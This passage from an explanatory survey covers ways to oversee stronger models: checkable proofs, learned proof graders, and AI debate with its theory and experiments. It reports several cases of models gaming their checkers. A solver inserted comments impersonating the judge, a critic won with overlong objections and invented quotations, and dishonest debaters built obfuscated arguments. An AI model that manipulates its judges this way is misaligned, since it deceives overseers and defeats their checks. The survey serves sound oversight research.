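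where s is a small number chosen in advance. The bound applies to each question separately, even if the prover knows the checker's code and has unlimited computing power. A benchmark score gives only an average, which can't tell a user whether the answer to a particular question is right.

The experiment concerns the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198 it is 18, and the prover supplies the whole numbers 4 and −5 as proof. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18.

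Suppose a prover claims the answer is 9. It would need whole numbers a and b with 252a + 198b = 9, but the left-hand side is always a multiple of 18. If it claims 36, it can offer 8 × 252 − 10 × 198 = 36, but the checker finds that 36 doesn't divide 198. The checker never accepts a wrong answer for this task, so s is 0.

Amit and colleagues trained a small model, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

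| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs, with intermediate calculations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate calculations made the biggest difference. The model writes out steps of Euclid's algorithm, a method for finding common divisors, before it gives the proof. A simple program then removes these steps, so the checker receives only the two numbers it needs. If the model gives a right answer without a valid proof, the user can ask again, but the user is never misled into accepting a wrong answer.

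This method works only if somebody can define the right answer exactly and write a sound checker for it. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task. The guarantee assumes the checker carries out every test correctly, which a program usually does and a person may not. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore treats human mistakes during checking as part of the problem.

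Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a learned checker of prose. Kirchner and colleagues report that an attack failed for 8,000 training steps, but a longer attack, or one with a different reward, might succeed. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions researchers who obtained stronger guarantees by examining the internals of the model being checked, but their method doesn't yet scale to larger problems.

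### Learned checkers for written proofs

A program can grade a school problem by comparing the final answer with the correct one. *ProofVerifier* (2026) points out that a written proof has no such answer, so the reward has to depend on the whole argument. Several groups have therefore trained models to grade proofs.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its score and s was the mathematician's. It could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if the faults it reported weren't there. They therefore added a second grader to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. By the second grader's assessment, the average quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

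They then trained a prover to write a proof followed by a review of it. The proof's score counted for 76 per cent of the reward and the accuracy of the review for 24 per cent. If a proof deserves 0, the prover still earns 0.24 for an accurate review but nothing for a review that rates the proof as perfect.

The final system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it reached a limit. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so this is good evidence that a learned grader can train a strong prover. But the same model wrote and checked the proofs, so we can't learn much from this result about weaker checkers.

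In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller checker, with 4 billion parameters, on examples labeled using Lean. They had Claude write each proof in prose and in Lean side by side, without feedback from Lean. They labeled the steps before the first failure as correct and the rest as incorrect, and used another model to discard cases where only the Lean code was wrong. They then trained the checker on the prose and the labels, without the Lean code.

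On 200 new proofs, the share it labelled correctly at every step rose from 48 to 75 per cent. Four leading commercial models scored between 72 and 80 per cent, and all four mislabelled 26 of the same proofs. Some of those shared mistakes may be errors in the reference labels. Claude Opus 5 reviewed steps from the two most common categories of mathematical error and judged 43 per cent of them sound.

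The small checker did less well at choosing between proofs of olympiad problems. Given 16 attempts, it picked a correct one 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for a random choice. A checker trained on human labels managed 33.2 per cent. It accepted about 79 per cent of all the proofs, although only 30 per cent were correct, so its approval was very weak evidence that a proof was correct.

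A stricter rule is to check each proof several times and accept it only if every check passes. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses eight checks, and its system outperformed GPT-5.5 at judging proofs. Repeated checks catch errors that a model detects only sometimes, but not errors it never detects. They also reject more correct proofs. If each check has an independent 5 per cent chance of rejecting a correct proof, eight checks reject about a third of correct proofs (1 − 0.95^8).

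### Solving first, writing up afterwards

A proof assistant's tactics can search by any method, because the kernel checks only the finished proof. Similarly, the intermediate calculations of Amit and colleagues' model are removed before checking. In ordinary work, an overseer can also ask for the finished result separately from the steps that led to it.

Suppose a bakery asks a model how much flour to order for next month. The model can try several forecasts and abandon most of them. It then writes a separate justification. Each line is either a figure with its source, such as last year's sales, or one calculation that cites earlier lines. A short program can repeat the calculations and confirm that the last one gives the amount to order. This test would have rejected the library solution that left out the addition.

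If the writer can't justify a step, the problem should go back to the solver, because a writer told to make a fixed answer convincing might otherwise invent a justification that only sounds right. The bakery's staff would still have to decide whether last year's sales are a good guide to next month's.

The overseer should also keep the original chain of thought, which is more likely to show the model's reasons, and avoid rewarding the model for how that chain of thought looks. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training the chain of thought to please a checker might teach a model to hide its intentions.

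## Debate, where the judge checks only a disputed step

A model trained against a single verifier still writes for a reader who checks every step. Some arguments are too long for that, so a judge may have to decide after checking only a few steps.

Spot checks usually miss a rare error. If one step in 10,000 is false, checking 100 at random finds it 1% of the time. But if an opponent can always say which half of the remaining steps contains the error, the judge is left with 5,000 steps, then 2,500, and just one after 14 rounds.

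Random checks work much better when a few mistakes can't change the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 human judgements and changes only if more than 5 per cent of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 500 judgements must be wrong, and 60 random checks will find at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) build a checking method on this idea in *How to Avoid Debate*. In the version that needs the fewest human judgements, the number needed depends only on the share of judgements that can be wrong without changing the conclusion, not on the length of the argument. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer to make conclusions more robust. If a single wrong answer can change the conclusion, a checker facing one prover may have to check every answer.

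### Spreading one error over a whole proof

A prover can rewrite a fully formal argument as a probabilistically checkable proof, in which random checks catch even a single error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states that a checker can get useful evidence from just three random bits of such a proof, and that repeating the check strengthens the evidence.

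The rewriting works because a polynomial of degree d that is not 0 everywhere can be 0 at no more than d points. Each step becomes an equation, such as x − y − z = 0 for the claim that x is the sum of y and z. The left-hand side is 0 if the step is right and nonzero if it is wrong, so 10,000 steps give 10,000 numbers that should all be 0. The prover finds the polynomial of degree at most 9,999 that passes through these numbers and writes a table of its values at a million points. If every step is right, all million values are 0. If one step is wrong, no more than 9,999 of them are 0, so about 99 per cent are nonzero and checking one value at random will probably reveal the error. A dishonest prover could fill the table with zeros, so the checker must also test that the table matches the proof, but this too requires reading only a few random places.

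This requires an equation for every step, but nobody can write one for a claim like "this study has a clear methodological flaw", which we can test only by asking a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem about these proofs fails once a computation depends on such human judgments. The main theorem about interactive proofs, in which a checker questions one powerful prover, fails too. Adding a second prover with the opposite goal avoids the problem.

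### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue against each other. Both models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as a question for experiment.

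They use prime counting to show how little the judge may have to do. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. She has to split her total between two smaller ranges, and Bob disputes the count for one of them.

| Range | Alice's count | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
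| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 | 91 |

The judge confirms that each pair of numbers adds up, then that 91 is 7 × 13 and so isn't prime. A dispute about the primes up to a billion billion would take only 60 rounds, although nobody could write out the full list.

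Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with a judge who does only a moderate amount of calculation. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with short proofs the judge can check. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes. In the example, Bob has to know the right count for every range Alice mentions.

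### An error neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report experiments in which people debated physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The number 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is a small example. A quick test shows that it isn't prime: if it were, dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 2,274. The test doesn't find the factors. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime because none of the 24 primes up to 89 divides it. Twenty-three of her 24 claims are true. Bob knows from the test that one is false, but if he can't do the divisions, he has to guess which one, and he will be right 1 time in 24.

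Bob could do 24 divisions himself, but Barnes and Christiano's example is the 617-digit number RSA-2048, for which the same argument would contain more than 10^305 claims.

Bob tells the judge that there is an error somewhere, and Alice says there isn't. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, almost any step the judge checks will be true. Barnes and Christiano don't think the example with primes would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that his test is much easier than finding factors. They found no such defence against the physics arguments. To build an argument of that kind, the dishonest debater keeps adding plausible sub-claims, each with about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, until enough of them are false to support the wrong answer.

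They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to break it. The PSPACE theorem therefore applies to real debaters much less than it seemed to. In the abc dispute, by contrast, the critics could name the step they doubted.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Alice can't hide an error this way if she has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For 8,051 she would have to show all 24 divisions, and Bob could find the wrong one by reading them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper turns this into a method called doubly-efficient debate:

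1. Alice writes out the complete argument.
2. Bob reads it and either accepts it or names a step he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest debater wins against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, and the number of human judgements stays constant. The theorem requires that the argument be short enough to write out, that careful people could in principle check all of it, and that the debaters can predict what people would say about each step. It also assumes that each side can question separate copies of the other, which can't coordinate their answers.

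People often disagree, so in another version Alice states probabilities. In one example, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because of a flaw, predicting that three quarters of human raters would recognise it. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge asks the raters, and Alice wins if the share who recognise the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

This version also requires that small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. If each probability is wrong by at most δ, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than Kδ, and the number of human judgements grows with K². In an argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right, lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99.9 per cent lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37 per cent. K is then at least 632 and K² is about 400,000, so checking all 1,000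 steps would take fewer judgements. Even when K is 1, the published rules have the judge sample the disputed judgement about 20 million times. These numbers were convenient for the proof, but nobody could run the method with them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of the theorem in Lean, with different constants, and advise readers to trust those.

The more basic limitation is that the model must write out all of its reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach its answer by a short calculation whose human-readable version is too long for it to produce.

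### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Alice can leave most of the argument unwritten. Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
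3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A program works out what these imply for the original claim. If they don't fit Bob's earlier figure, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates in the comparison.

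For 8,051, Bob can say that the number isn't prime, that exactly one of Alice's 24 claims is false, and that each claim is equally likely to be the false one. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. Suppose she then says that Bob's probability of 23/24 is too low for the claim that 41 doesn't divide 8,051. If she doesn't know which claim is false, a challenge like this gains her 1/24 in 23 cases out of 24 and loses her 23/24 in the other. Her average gain is therefore zero, even though Bob hasn't found the factor.

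Bob can also use this tactic when Alice is right. The number 8,053 is prime, and the same 24 claims prove it. If Bob falsely says that exactly one of them is wrong, his probability for each is off by only 1/24. Alice therefore gains very little by exposing him, and with a million claims she would gain only a millionth.

The theorem therefore guarantees Alice a worthwhile reward only if her argument is stable. A breakdown into sub-claims is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For the 24 claims about primes, ρ is 24, because an error probability of 1/24 for each claim can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. The paper's example of a stable argument is about whether most studies support a drug. If 40 out of 60 do, the majority disappears only when at least 10 of those 40 are overturned. An error probability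 of 1/4 for each of the 40 can cause this, so ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 if 4,000 out of 6,000 studies supported the drug.

For a debate with d levels of sub-claims, the theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her breakdown is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. He needs only a limited amount of computation beyond hers.

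Soundness doesn't require stability. Alice may lose if her only argument for a true claim is unstable, but instability doesn't help her win with false claims.

The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. It also requires few sub-claims at each level, since the bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the right answers, which nobody has during real training, so training would have to find him some other way.

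The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected paper is dated July 2026.

One false step invalidates a mathematical proof, so proofs are often unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate sub-claims that rest on evidence. This division seems sensible because Lean can check long chains of steps that must all be right.

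### Experiments with weaker judges

Experiments use simpler rules, and usually a critic comments on a finished answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model argued for its solution, either alone or with a second copy of itself as critic. The table shows how the critic changed the judge's score, which counts performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

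| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Five pairs of models are too few to show that this holds generally. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

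Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known technologies, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent (guessing would score 50), while hearing a single advocate didn't help. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, though that fall could be due to chance.

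Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but researchers have only recently tested it on capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to manipulate the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Training a critic alongside the solver largely prevented this.

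| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed close to its best level with a critic and fell without one. That stability matters more, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. With no length limit, it wrote long objections and won almost every debate. Limiting objections to 150 words or fewer prevented this, but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

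Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with less compute by generating many answers and keeping those the judge preferred. On programming problems, selecting the answers a weak judge preferred lowered accuracy, and adding a critic corrected this. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms made no clear difference. Adding a reply to the critic helped with code and puzzles but reduced accuracy on Lean proofs. The main experiment had only 28 questions.

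Results from 2025 were also mixed. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), an evolutionary search kept the debating instructions that won most often, and the judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four games did worse as the stronger system improved.

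The training goal matters too. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that a critic gains nothing by minimising its worst-case losses, because in the worst case its opponent is always right and every strategy loses every round. Training it to minimise regret, the shortfall from the best result a debater could have achieved, avoids this problem in the paper's example.

### Asking the opponent to name the step

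Suppose a shipping company uses a model to check whether any of its 4,000 contracts lets the customer cancel without notice, and the model's answer is that none does. The company can use a second model to try to prove the first one wrong. If the second model cites clause 9 of contract 2,113, a lawyer can settle the dispute by reading that clause.

The lawyer learns very little if the second model's reply is only that there is probably such a clause somewhere. A random sample would probably miss a single bad contract, so the company may have to pay for a full review. If the company instead wanted to know whether most of its contracts allow cancellation, a few misread contracts would rarely change the answer. A lawyer could confirm that answer from 100 random contracts, unless the split is close.
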